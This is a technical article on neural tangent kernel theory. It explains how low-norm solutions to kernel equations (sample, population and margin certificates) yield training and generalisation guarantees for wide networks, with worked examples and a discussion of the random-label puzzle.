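# Small-norm certificates for neural tangent kernels: proving generalisation from a low-norm solution to a kernel equation

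## Background: kernels, function norms and wide networks

In the theory of neural networks, a small-norm certificate is a function that exactly or nearly solves a certain equation and whose norm, or size, is below a known bound. The equation relates a dataset's labels to the network's neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that can be computed before training. If such a function exists, one can prove that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step to reduce its training error, will succeed, and often also that the trained network will be right on new data. The proofs concern very wide networks because these behave almost like kernel regression, an older technique whose mathematics is linear and well understood.

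### The random-label puzzle

Classical learning theory explains success on new data through the class of models that a method can choose from. If the class is too inflexible to match arbitrary labels, a model from it that fits the training data has probably found a real pattern. Large neural networks, however, can match arbitrary labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on true labels and then, with the same settings, on random ones. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.6 million parameters, fit the whole training set of CIFAR10 (50,000 images in ten classes) in both cases. Without weight decay or data augmentation, it classified 85.75% of the test images correctly after training on true labels and 9.78%, about chance level, after training on random ones. On ImageNet, which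 has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels without any tuning for that task.

The two runs share their architecture, parameter count and optimiser. A bound on test error that depends only on these must be at least 90%, the error of the random-label run, so it is useless for the other run. The runs differ in their labels, so an explanation needs a quantity that depends on the labels. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler point out in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that kernel methods show the same behaviour. One can therefore study the puzzle in kernel methods, where the mathematics is easier.

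### Kernels and their norms

A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. For any inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the n × n matrix K with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ), called the kernel matrix, must be positive semidefinite, meaning that cᵀKc ≥ 0 for every vector c. A familiar example is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, with γ setting the distance over which it falls.

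Each kernel comes with exactly one space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, build it from the bottom up. Start with weighted sums of the kernel centred at finitely many points, f = Σᵢ aᵢ k(·, xᵢ), and give each the squared norm aᵀKa. Then add the limits of all convergent sequences of such sums. The result has the "reproducing" property that gives the space its name: f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩, so reading off a function's value at x is the same as taking an inner product with the kernel centred there. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

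|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k(·, x) − k(·, x′)‖.

A function of small norm therefore cannot change much between inputs that are close under the kernel.

A second description of the norm makes that price explicit. The integral operator T sends a function g to its kernel-weighted average over the data distribution, (Tg)(x) = E[k(x, x′)g(x′)], where x′ is a random input. T smooths whatever it acts on. Its eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, … are the functions that it merely rescales, Tφᵢ = λᵢφᵢ, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … > 0, and one can choose them orthonormal under the data distribution. For a continuous kernel on a compact domain, Mercer's theorem rebuilds the kernel from them: k(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′). The rescaled functions √λᵢ φᵢ form an orthonormal basis of the RKHS. A function f = Σᵢ cᵢφᵢ has coefficient cᵢ/√λᵢ in that basis, and so

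‖f‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ.

The mean square of f is Σᵢ cᵢ². The squared RKHS norm weights each term by 1/λᵢ, giving Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ.

One of the monograph's examples is the first-order periodic Sobolev kernel on the interval from 0 to 1. With uniformly distributed inputs, its eigenfunctions are the constant function and the sine and cosine waves, and a wave that completes j cycles has eigenvalue 1/j². The waves √2 cos(2πx) and √2 cos(20πx) have the same mean square, 1, but their squared RKHS norms are 1 and 100. Under the smoother second-order kernel, whose eigenvalues fall as 1/j⁴, the second wave's squared norm is 10,000. Changing the data distribution changes the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues but not the RKHS norm of a given function f, which depends only on the kernel. One can therefore bound the norm from a finite sample, from the whole distribution, or from a formula for f.

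### The minimum-norm interpolant

Let y = (y₁, …, yₙ) be the labels of n training inputs, and suppose K is invertible. Infinitely many functions may fit all the labels exactly. The minimum-norm interpolant f̂ is the one with the smallest RKHS norm. Kanagawa and colleagues show how to find it with a projection argument.

Split any interpolating function f into a part f₁ in the span of k(·, x₁), …, k(·, xₙ) and a part f₂ orthogonal to that span. By the reproducing property f₂(xᵢ) = ⟨f₂, k(·, xᵢ)⟩ = 0, so the second part contributes nothing at the training inputs and f₁ already fits every label. Since ‖f‖² = ‖f₁‖² + ‖f₂‖², dropping f₂ can only lower the norm. What is left has the form f₁ = Σᵢ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ), and fitting the labels means solving Kα = y. There is one solution, α = K⁻¹y, so f₁ is the same function whichever f one began with. It is f̂, and

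‖f̂‖² = αᵀKα = yᵀK⁻¹KK⁻¹y = yᵀK⁻¹y.

Every function that fits the labels therefore has squared norm at least yᵀK⁻¹y. Certificates use this inequality to bound yᵀK⁻¹y from above. If any function h satisfies h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i and has norm at most B, then yᵀK⁻¹y ≤ B². This bound doesn't require inverting K, and it also holds for every other sample labelled by h, whereas computing yᵀK⁻¹y directly gives its value for only one dataset.

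Zhang and colleagues doubted that a small norm has anything to do with accuracy on new data. They fitted the MNIST handwritten digits exactly by solving Kα = y and got a test error of 1.2%, with a solution of norm about 220. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm to 390. They concluded that the minimum norm is "not predictive of generalization performance". But the preprocessing changes the kernel, and norms under different kernels have no common scale. For example, multiplying k by 4 halves every norm without changing the interpolant's predictions. The MNIST result is a good reason not to compare raw norms across kernels, but the random-label puzzle requires comparing different labels under one kernel.

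Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) raise a more general objection in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a *class* of models to generalisation. Many newer explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the one model that training returns, such as its low norm, and they argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to generalisation. For kernels, this gap seems narrower to me than their argument suggests.

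Classical theory has generalisation theorems for the class of functions with norm at most B. To apply them, we must show that the trained network belongs to such a class, with B chosen independently of the sample. A certificate built from the target function can show this.

### The neural tangent kernel

For a network with output f(x; W) and random initial weights W₀, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of the output's gradients at two inputs, with respect to the weights:

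k(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; W₀), ∇f(x′; W₀)⟩.

The neural tangent kernel at inputs x and x′ is large when a small change of weights that raises the network's output at x also raises it at x′. Jacot and colleagues proved that this random quantity converges to a fixed kernel as the layers of a fully connected network grow infinitely wide, and that it keeps that value throughout training.

Much of the theory uses a network with two layers,

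f(x; W) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣᵀx),

where m is the width, the number of hidden neurons. The first-layer weights wᵣ start as standard Gaussian vectors and gradient descent trains them. The second-layer weights aᵣ are random signs that never change. The function max(0, z) is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers and blocks negative ones. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, derives the kernel as follows. The gradient with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if neuron r is active on x (that is, if wᵣᵀx > 0) and zero otherwise. The inner product of two gradients is then ⟨x, x′⟩ times the fraction of neurons active on both inputs. As m grows, that fraction tends to the probability that a Gaussian vector w has a positive inner product with both x and x′. Only the direction of w within the plane of x and x′ matters, every direction in the plane is equally likely, and the two half-circles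 of favourable directions overlap in an arc of π minus the angle between the inputs. For inputs of unit length this gives

k(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩ (π − arccos⟨x, x′⟩) / (2π).

An example with two training points shows how the norm depends on the labels. For two unit inputs 10 degrees apart, k(x, x) = 0.5 and k(x, x′) ≈ 0.465. If both labels are 1, the squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y is 2/(0.5 + 0.465) ≈ 2.1. If the labels are 1 and −1, it is 2/(0.5 − 0.465) ≈ 57. The kernel can fit both pairs of labels exactly, but the second requires a squared norm about 27 times as large. At 60 degrees, the squared norm is 3 for equal labels and 6 for opposite labels. Random labels on a crowded dataset produce many close pairs with opposite labels, which require a large norm to fit.

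The kernel describes how training changes the network's outputs. With squared loss ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and step size η, one step of gradient descent moves the weights by −η Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ). To first order, this moves the output at any input x by −η Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ). In a very wide network, the gradients hardly change during training. Each neuron contributes only a 1/√m share of the output, so tiny shifts in every wᵣ add up to a large change in f while nearly all neurons stay active on the same inputs. For a smooth activation with second derivative at most β, Telgarsky bounds the gap between the network and its linear approximation by β‖W − W₀‖²/(2√m), which vanishes as m grows if the total movement stays bounded. (*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) puts the width required for a full proof at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ neurons, even for its small examples.) With k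 fixed, the vector u(t) of training predictions after t steps satisfies the linear equation u(t+1) − y = (I − ηK)(u(t) − y). If the initial outputs are close to zero, the remaining error is therefore about (I − ηK)ᵗy.

The error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ shrinks by a factor 1 − ημ at each step. Labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are therefore quick to learn, and they also have a small yᵀK⁻¹y. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, use this to explain why networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones. If K is invertible and η is small enough, training converges to the minimum-norm interpolant plus a term from the random initial function that vanishes at the training inputs. In the linear approximation, yᵀK⁻¹y is also the squared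 distance that the weights travel when the initial outputs are near zero. This answers the puzzle in outline, since the same network can fit both true and random labels but its weights must travel further to fit the random ones.

The frozen-kernel theory describes one regime, and practical networks are mostly outside it. Telgarsky remarks that the usual conditions for staying near initialisation fail "almost immediately" in practice, often within one or two steps. A frozen kernel also excludes feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal representations to the task. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives that as the reason the fixed-kernel dynamics "cannot be the crux of deep learning", and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a different infinite-width limit in which networks do learn features. The advantage of the frozen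 kernel is that it is tractable. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), generalisation within its regime reduces to how well the target aligns with the kernel's spectrum.

### Where the term "certificate" comes from

Checking that alignment directly requires the eigenfunctions of T, and for most data nobody can compute them. Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright (2020), in *Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem*, met this obstacle with a deep ReLU network that had to separate two curves on a sphere, one curve per class. They wanted to show that the initial error ζ, the difference between the untrained network's output and the correct labels, lies mainly along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. Instead of finding the eigenfunctions, they looked for a function g with

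‖Tg − ζ‖ ≤ δ₁ and ‖g‖ ≤ δ₂,

where both norms are root mean squares over the data distribution. They called such a g a certificate.

To see why a certificate helps, suppose that Tg = ζ exactly and write ζ = Σᵢ cᵢφᵢ. Then g has coefficients cᵢ/λᵢ, and the bound on its norm gives |cᵢ| ≤ δ₂λᵢ for every i. The error therefore has small components wherever the eigenvalues are small, and we can show this without computing either. *Deep Networks Provably Classify Data on Curves* (2021) uses the same reasoning. Finding a certificate is also easier than diagonalising T, since an approximate solution is enough and only its norm matters. Buchanan and colleagues constructed a certificate for one symmetric arrangement, a pair of coaxial circles, and left general curves open.

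The idea predates the name. Buchanan and colleagues observed that their condition bounds an RKHS norm (the sum of cᵢ²/λᵢ², stricter than the sum of cᵢ²/λᵢ above) and that similar conditions appear throughout work on shallower networks, citing Ghorbani and colleagues (2020), Ji and Telgarsky (2020), and Nitanda and Suzuki (2021). In this wider sense, certificates take a sample, population or margin form, depending on the equation the function has to solve.

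## Which equation to solve and which norm to keep small

### Fitting the sample

A sample certificate is a function h in the RKHS that fits all n training labels exactly and has norm at most B. By the projection argument above, one exists exactly when yᵀK⁻¹y ≤ B², so the equation to solve is Kα = y. Arora and colleagues use this form. It needs no assumption about where the labels came from, and anyone with the data can compute the norm before training.

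Two unit inputs with inner product 0.9 are about 26 degrees apart. For the two-layer ReLU network, k(x, x) = 0.5 and k(x, x′) ≈ 0.385. The kernel matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 0.885 and 0.1146. Equal labels lie along (1, 1) and give yᵀK⁻¹y = 2/0.885 ≈ 2.26. Opposite labels lie along (1, −1) and give 2/0.1146 ≈ 17.5, about 7.7 times as large.

When K is invertible, every set of labels, even random ones, has a sample certificate, so only the size of B is informative. The value of yᵀK⁻¹y on one sample also doesn't determine how large it will become with more data. It never decreases as the sample grows, because each new label adds a constraint on the interpolant. It is at most B² for every sample if and only if the target function lies in the RKHS and has norm at most B.

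### Solving the equation on the whole distribution

A population certificate uses the data distribution in place of the sample. Buchanan and colleagues use a function g with ‖Tg − ζ‖ ≤ δ₁ and ‖g‖ ≤ δ₂, where ζ is the network's initial error. The bound δ₁ limits the error that may remain after training, and δ₂ controls how long training takes to remove the rest. Both norms are L² norms (root mean squares), so it is not obvious how this condition compares with a bound on an RKHS norm.

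The source condition puts the two on one scale. Nitanda and Suzuki (2020), in *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime*, assume that the target has the form TˢG for some square-integrable function G and some exponent s between 1/2 and 1. The power Tˢ multiplies the coefficient along each eigenfunction φᵢ by λᵢˢ. If the target has coefficients cᵢ, then

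‖G‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ²ˢ.

At s = 1/2 this is the squared RKHS norm, so the condition means the target is in the RKHS. At s = 1 the target equals TG, and G is an exact population certificate. A larger s is a stricter requirement and gives faster learning rates. If g is an exact certificate for a function f, then ‖f‖² ≤ λ₁‖g‖², with the RKHS norm on the left, so f also has a sample certificate of norm at most √λ₁ ‖g‖ on every sample.

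The converse fails. One counterexample, under the first-order Sobolev kernel from the background section, where a wave with j cycles has eigenvalue 1/j², is the function with coefficient 1/j² on each cosine wave √2 cos(2πjx). This function is the parabola √2π²(x² − x + 1/6) on [0, 1], repeated with period 1, and it has a kink wherever two copies meet. Its squared RKHS norm is Σⱼ j⁻⁴ · j² = π²/6, or about 1.64. An exact population certificate would have squared norm Σⱼ j⁻⁴ · j⁴, which is infinite, so the kink keeps the function out of the range of T even though the function is in the RKHS.

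Buchanan and colleagues do not identify the RKHS whose norm their condition bounds. It is the RKHS of the kernel composed with itself,

k₂(x, x′) = E[k(x, z)k(z, x′)],

where z is a random input. To check this, note that the integral operator of k₂ applies T twice. It therefore has the same eigenfunctions as T, with eigenvalues λᵢ², and the squared norm in its RKHS is Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ². If Tg = f, this is exactly ‖g‖². The Sobolev example agrees: composing the first-order kernel with itself under uniform inputs turns the eigenvalues 1/j² into 1/j⁴, those of the second-order kernel. (Buchanan and colleagues attribute the bounded norm to the initial network function, but the function on the right of their equation is the initial error.)

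Unlike the norm of the original RKHS, the composed norm depends on the data distribution. If the density of inputs in some region halves, g must double there to leave Tg unchanged. This is why the δ₂ that Buchanan and colleagues allow grows as the inverse square root of the lowest density. Their δ₂ is also proportional to 1/m because their kernel grows in proportion to m. If the kernel is divided by m, the allowed norm does not shrink with the width, apart from logarithmic factors.

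The stricter form also separates good labels from bad ones more sharply. Suppose the distribution puts half its mass on each of the two inputs above. Then T has eigenvalues 0.443 and 0.0573, and ‖g‖² is 5.1 for equal labels and 305 for opposite ones. The ratio between the two labelings is therefore 60, compared with 7.7 under the less strict form.

The population form has the advantage of dealing with unseen inputs from the start. Many proofs about the training sample rely on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which, as Nitanda and Suzuki note, tends to zero as the sample grows. A condition on T avoids that eigenvalue but requires some knowledge of the target and the distribution, whereas a sample certificate needs only the data.

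### Getting the sign right

A classifier only has to output the right sign. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, therefore use an inequality instead of an equation. They look for a function v that assigns to every possible initial weight vector w a vector v(w) of length at most 1, such that

y · E[⟨v(w), x⟩ · 1(wᵀx > 0)] ≥ γ

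for every labelled input (x, y). The expectation is over a standard Gaussian w, and 1(wᵀx > 0) equals 1 if a neuron with weights w is active on x and 0 otherwise. The number γ > 0 is the margin.

One can read v as a plan for moving each neuron r from its initial weights wᵣ by aᵣv(wᵣ)/√m. To first order, the output at x changes by the average over neurons of ⟨v(wᵣ), x⟩ · 1(wᵣᵀx > 0), which is close to the expectation above when m is large. The whole weight matrix moves a distance of at most 1, and the output at every input shifts towards its label by about γ or more.

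Seen as a function of x, the expectation belongs to the RKHS and has norm at most 1. Dividing it by γ gives a function h of norm at most 1/γ with y·h(x) ≥ 1 everywhere. A margin certificate is thus a sample or population condition with the equation relaxed: the outputs must reach the labels ±1 but may overshoot them. For a finite sample, let γ₁ be the largest margin that any function of RKHS norm 1 achieves. Then

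1/γ₁² = min ỹᵀK⁻¹ỹ over all vectors ỹ with ỹᵢyᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

The choice ỹ = y is allowed, so 1/γ₁² is never larger than yᵀK⁻¹y. For the two inputs with inner product 0.9, the two quantities are equal, and γ₁ is 0.67 for equal labels and 0.24 for opposite ones. They can differ when there is a third point, as with unit inputs at 0, 30 and 60 degrees on a circle, labelled −1, 1 and 1. The smallest-norm function that fits the first two labels has squared norm 14.4 and takes the value 1.4 at 60 degrees. It already classifies the third point correctly, so 1/γ₁² = 14.4. Fitting the third label exactly raises the squared norm to 15.1, which is yᵀK⁻¹y.

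Requiring v(w) to have length at most 1 for every w is stricter than bounding the RKHS norm, which only limits the average squared length. The stricter bound limits how far each neuron has to move, and so how many neurons switch between active and inactive. Ji and Telgarsky show that the function achieving γ₁ has length at most 1/γ₁ everywhere. Scaling it by γ₁ therefore meets the requirement, but reduces the guaranteed margin from γ₁ to γ₁². They prefer to construct v directly where possible.

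This control is what lets them prove their main result with comparatively few neurons. For a target training loss ε and a failure probability of order p, let

c = 4(√(2 ln(4n/p)) + ln(4/ε))/γ.

If the width is at least 4096c²/γ⁶, gradient descent on the logistic loss with a step size η of at most 1 brings the average training loss to ε within about 2c²/(ηε) steps. The required width therefore grows only logarithmically with n, 1/ε and 1/p, whereas earlier results needed it to grow polynomially with at least one of them. It grows much faster as the margin γ shrinks, as γ⁻⁸ once c² is included. Up to logarithmic factors, about 1/(γ⁴ε²) samples are enough for gradient descent to reach a test error of ε, and about 1/(γ²ε) are enough for stochastic gradient descent, which here uses each sample once.

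If no two inputs are parallel, a positive margin exists for any labels, so here too only its size is informative. Random labels make the margin small. Giving each of the n points equal weight in the dual formula for γ₁² yields an upper bound with expected value 1/(2n), so by Markov's inequality γ₁ is at most √(5/n) with probability at least 0.9. Ji and Telgarsky give the bound as 1/√(20n). That constant cannot be right, because γ₁ equals 1/√(2n) for n orthogonal inputs whatever their labels, but the 1/√n scaling still holds. By contrast, if a linear classifier separates the data with margin γ₀, setting v(w) to the classifier's unit direction for every w gives γ = γ₀/2 for any sample size.

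Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, allow some points to miss the margin. They take a ReLU network of depth L, linearise it at its initial weights, and consider all the functions obtained by moving each layer's weights a distance of at most R/√m. (Their network multiplies its output by √m, so these moves change the output by an amount that does not vanish with width.) These reference functions measure how easy the data are to classify. After one pass of stochastic gradient descent, a weight setting picked at random from the run has an expected misclassification rate of at most

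4 × (the lowest average logistic loss of any reference function on the sample) + O(LR/√n) + O(√(ln(1/p)/n)).

A larger R gives a better reference function but a larger second term. The proof requires a width of order n⁷, which grows much faster with n than the width Ji and Telgarsky require, but it covers deep networks with every layer trained. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (2019) uses the same kind of reference class for both full-batch and stochastic gradient descent.

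Cao and Gu also connect the reference functions to the kernel, by choosing a vector ỹ with ỹᵢyᵢ ≥ 1 and solving for the smallest weight change that produces it. This requires R to be about √(ỹᵀK⁻¹ỹ), up to logarithmic factors. The error bound then becomes L√(ỹᵀK⁻¹ỹ/n) at the best ỹ, plus the last term above. Apart from the difference in kernels, the smallest value of √(ỹᵀK⁻¹ỹ) is 1/γ₁, so the two papers measure the difficulty of a classification task by nearly the same number.

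### The margin for two-bit parity

Ji and Telgarsky work out one non-linear task in full. The input has d coordinates. The first two are either (±1, 0), labelled 1, or (0, ±1), labelled −1, and the other d − 2 are random signs independent of the label. Dividing the input by √(d − 1) gives it unit length. Rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees shows that the label is the parity of two signs, which no linear classifier can compute.

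Their v(w) depends only on the first two coordinates of a neuron's initial weights w. It is a unit vector along the half-axis nearest to those coordinates, pointing outwards if that half-axis is horizontal and inwards if it is vertical. This strengthens the response of neurons that respond mainly to the first input coordinate and weakens the response of those that respond mainly to the second. The directions are reversed for neurons whose output sign aᵣ is −1.

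Ji and Telgarsky prove that the margin is at least 1/(60d). For large d, calculating the expectation directly gives about 1/(√2·πd), or 1/(4.4d). One factor of about 1/√d comes from the size of each informative coordinate, and another arises because the d − 2 noise coordinates largely determine which neurons are active.

With stochastic gradient descent, a margin of order 1/d means about d² samples are enough to reach any fixed accuracy. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches an earlier lower bound by Colin Wei and colleagues for every classifier based on the infinite-width kernel, so the margin gives the right sample size for this task. The bound for full-batch gradient descent is looser, at about d⁴ samples.

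The required width grows as d⁸, and even with the sharper value of the margin the formula requires more than 10²⁰ neurons for d = 20. Some growth with d is unavoidable in this kind of proof. Ji and Telgarsky show that with √(d − 2)/4 neurons or fewer (and d at least 20), there is a 50% chance that no movement of the linearised weights classifies four chosen points correctly. But for d = 10,000 this bound rules out only networks of up to 24 neurons, so the true requirement could lie almost anywhere between √d and d⁸.

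### Loss, layers, initial output and tolerance

The choice between an equation and a margin largely follows the loss. With squared loss, the training error obeys a linear recursion, which is why sample and population certificates are so informative about the speed of training. Ji and Telgarsky note that the exact description Arora and colleagues obtain this way does not extend to logistic loss. Squared loss also penalises overshooting, so the value 1.4 in the three-point example would count as an error. Logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), keeps falling as a correct output grows. No finite weights minimise it, but multiplying a margin certificate by a large enough c makes the loss small. Because the loss falls exponentially, c only has to grow with the logarithm of 1/ε.

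The kernel, and hence the norm, depends on which layers are trained. Training the second layer as well as the first adds a positive semidefinite term to K, which can only lower yᵀK⁻¹y. Cao and Gu conclude that their bound is sharper than that of Arora and colleagues, who train only the first layer. Part of this gain is a change of scale, because training both layers also raises the diagonal of K from 0.5 to 1.5. For the two inputs with inner product 0.9, the squared norm falls to 0.72 for equal labels and 9.8 for opposite labels. Dividing the new kernel by 3 to restore the old diagonal makes these 2.1 and 29. The norm is then slightly smaller than under the first-layer kernel for equal labels, but much larger for opposite labels.

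Nitanda and Suzuki tested how the choice of which layers to train affects learning. They used inputs spread evenly over a circle and built targets from leading eigenfunctions of the first-layer kernel, the second-layer kernel or their sum. Each target had its smallest norm under the kernel it came from. Training only the wrong layer slowed learning markedly, while training both layers worked well in every case. Training both therefore seems safer when nothing is known about the target.

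A randomly initialised network usually has a non-zero output, which is part of the error that training must remove. Nitanda and Suzuki cancel this output exactly by pairing neurons that have identical input weights and opposite output signs. Arora and colleagues instead shrink the initial weights by a factor κ, but the width they require grows as κ shrinks. Ji and Telgarsky leave the output in place and scale up the certificate enough to outweigh it, which is the purpose of the term √(2 ln(4n/p)) in c. Cao and Gu do the same by enlarging their target values.

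Buchanan and colleagues keep the initial output in the equation as part of ζ. In a deep and sufficiently wide network, this output varies by only about 1/L across inputs, so the error is close to a function with two values, one for each class. Such a function is much easier to handle than a general random function.

That simplification is possible only because a population certificate may be approximate. Buchanan and colleagues replace the network's random kernel k with a deterministic formula k̂ and the error ζ with its two-valued version ζ̂, and solve T̂g = ζ̂ exactly, where T̂ is the integral operator of k̂. The triangle inequality then gives

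‖Tg − ζ‖ ≤ max|k − k̂| · ‖g‖ + ‖ζ − ζ̂‖.

Dividing the kernel by m makes both terms about 1/L, which determines the achievable δ₁. *Deep Networks Provably Classify Data on Curves* uses the same tolerance for its more general curves.

Allowing a tolerance weakens the ordering by s, because the leftover Tg − ζ can have a small mean square and still have an infinite RKHS norm. An approximate population certificate therefore doesn't guarantee a small sample certificate, though it can exist for functions that have no exact certificate. For the periodic parabola, keeping only the waves with up to 15 cycles gives a g of norm √15, about 3.9, and a δ₁ below 0.01, compared with the parabola's root mean square of 1.04. Keeping more waves lowers δ₁ but raises ‖g‖ without limit. If the eigenfunctions of T can approximate every square-integrable function, an approximate certificate exists for any target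 and any δ₁ > 0, so a useful result has to bound δ₁ and δ₂ together.

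## From a bounded norm to a guarantee on new data

A certificate limits the norm of a function, but the aim is a small error on inputs that the network has never seen. Telgarsky splits that error using a reference function h. The trained network's test error is the sum of

- its test error minus its training error,
- its training error minus that of h,
- the training error of h minus its test error,
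- the test error of h.

If h gives the right label for every input, as a sample certificate built from the target function does, the last two terms are zero. The proof must still show that the network fits the sample and that its test error is not much larger than its training error. A capacity argument bounds the gap between the two errors by measuring how flexible the small-norm functions are. A population certificate allows a more direct argument, which tracks the error over the whole distribution during training.

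### The capacity of a ball of functions

The Rademacher complexity of a class F measures how well its functions can match random signs on the sample:

Rad(F) = (1/n) E sup Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ).

The supremum runs over all f in F, and the εᵢ are independent signs, each 1 or −1 with probability 1/2. Take a loss with values between 0 and 1 that is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that changing a prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most that amount. Then, with probability at least 1 − p, every f in F satisfies

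test loss ≤ training loss + 2 Rad(F) + 3√(ln(2/p)/(2n)).

The random signs come from comparing the training sample with a second sample of n fresh inputs. The test loss is close to the average loss on the second sample, so the gap we need to bound is close to the difference between the two samples' average losses. Swapping the i-th points of the two samples flips the sign of the i-th term in this difference without changing the distribution of the difference, so we can choose each sign at random. A large gap then requires a function whose losses correlate with random signs. The factor 2 comes from having two samples, and the last term allows for an unrepresentative training sample.

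For the functions of RKHS norm at most B, the reproducing property turns Σᵢ εᵢf(xᵢ) into the inner product of f with Σᵢ εᵢk(·, xᵢ). By Cauchy–Schwarz, its largest value over the ball is B√(εᵀKε). The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, and the off-diagonal terms of εᵀKε average to zero because the signs are independent. Hence

Rad ≤ (B/n)√(E εᵀKε) = B√(tr K)/n.

For the two-layer ReLU kernel, k(x, x) = 1/2 for unit inputs, so tr K = n/2 and the complexity is at most B/√(2n). Setting B² = yᵀK⁻¹y and doubling this bound gives √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n). The network's width and the input dimension do not appear in this expression.

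The generalisation bound requires a B that does not depend on the sample, but yᵀK⁻¹y does. Arora and colleagues therefore apply the bound to the balls of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on simultaneously, dividing the failure probability among them, and use the smallest ball that contains the trained network. This adds a term of order 1/√n and a logarithm. A certificate built from the target function does not need this step, because its B does not depend on the sample.

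### How far the weights travel

The trained network also has to lie in the ball. Let Z be the matrix whose i-th column is the gradient ∇f(xᵢ; W₀). Then ZᵀZ is the kernel matrix of the finite network, which is close to K when m is large. In the linear approximation with zero initial output, the remaining error after t steps is −(I − ηK)ᵗy, so the next step moves the weights by ηZ(I − ηK)ᵗy. Summing over all steps gives a geometric series:

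W(∞) − W₀ = Z · η Σₜ (I − ηK)ᵗ · y = ZK⁻¹y.

The squared length of this displacement is yᵀK⁻¹ZᵀZK⁻¹y = yᵀK⁻¹y. After t steps, the contribution from the part of y along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ has reached a fraction 1 − (1 − ημ)ᵗ of its final value. If η is at most the inverse of the largest eigenvalue, stopping early only shortens the displacement, so the same radius bounds it at every step.

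Moving the weights a distance B changes the linearised output by a function of RKHS norm at most B, by the definition of the NTK. For the actual ReLU network, Arora and colleagues also have to account for neurons that switch on or off. Let D be the farthest that any neuron moves. If the least eigenvalue of K is at least μ₀, D is of order n/(μ₀√(mp)). A neuron can switch on or off for input xᵢ only if its initial response |wᵣᵀxᵢ| is at most D, and few neurons have initial responses that small. Accounting for them adds terms to the Rademacher complexity that shrink as 1/√m.

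### The theorem and its assumptions

Arora and colleagues consider independent samples with inputs of unit length and labels between −1 and 1. They assume the following.

- With probability at least 1 − p/3, the least eigenvalue of K is at least μ₀ > 0.
- The initial weights have scale κ of order μ₀p/n or smaller.
- The width m is at least κ⁻² times a polynomial in n, 1/μ₀ and 1/p.
- Gradient descent on the squared loss uses a step size η of order μ₀/n² or smaller and runs for at least about ln(n/p)/(ημ₀) steps.
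- The loss that measures test performance lies between 0 and 1, is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, and is zero when the prediction equals the label.

Then, with probability at least 1 − p, the test loss is at most

√(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n) + O(√(ln(n/(μ₀p))/n)).

For labels ±1 this also bounds the misclassification rate. The proof uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong sign and falls linearly to 0 as y·f(x) rises from 0 to 1. This loss is 1-Lipschitz and never smaller than the 0-1 loss.

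A positive least eigenvalue guarantees that training fits the sample. *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks* (2020) argues that such a small κ conflicts with the other conditions whenever the least eigenvalue is of order √n or less. That would rule out every dataset here, because the eigenvalues of K average 1/2. But shrinking κ does not change K, since a ReLU neuron's gradient depends only on the direction of its weights. It does make neurons switch on or off more easily, although the factor κ⁻² in the width offsets this. Nitanda and Suzuki's pairing of neurons does not need a small κ, so the objection applies to one method of initialisation, not to the capacity argument.

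If the target has RKHS norm at most B, the leading term is at most √(2B²/n) on every sample. For B = 3 and n = 1,800, this limit is 0.1. Arora and colleagues prove such bounds for linear functions and some polynomials.

### Random labels

Now let the labels be independent random signs. Since E yᵢyⱼ = 0 for i ≠ j, the expected value of yᵀK⁻¹y is tr K⁻¹, the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of K. By Cauchy–Schwarz, tr K⁻¹ · tr K ≥ n², so

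E yᵀK⁻¹y ≥ n²/tr K = 2n.

Substituting 2n into the leading term gives √(2 · 2n/n) = 2 at every sample size. The loss never exceeds 1, so the bound is useless, as it should be for labels that nobody can predict. The expected value of a square root can be smaller than the square root of the expected value, but the conclusion still holds. For each set of labels, n² ≤ (yᵀK⁻¹y)(yᵀKy), so the leading term is at least √(2n/yᵀKy). This lower bound is a convex function of yᵀKy, whose mean is n/2, so the expected leading term is at least 2.

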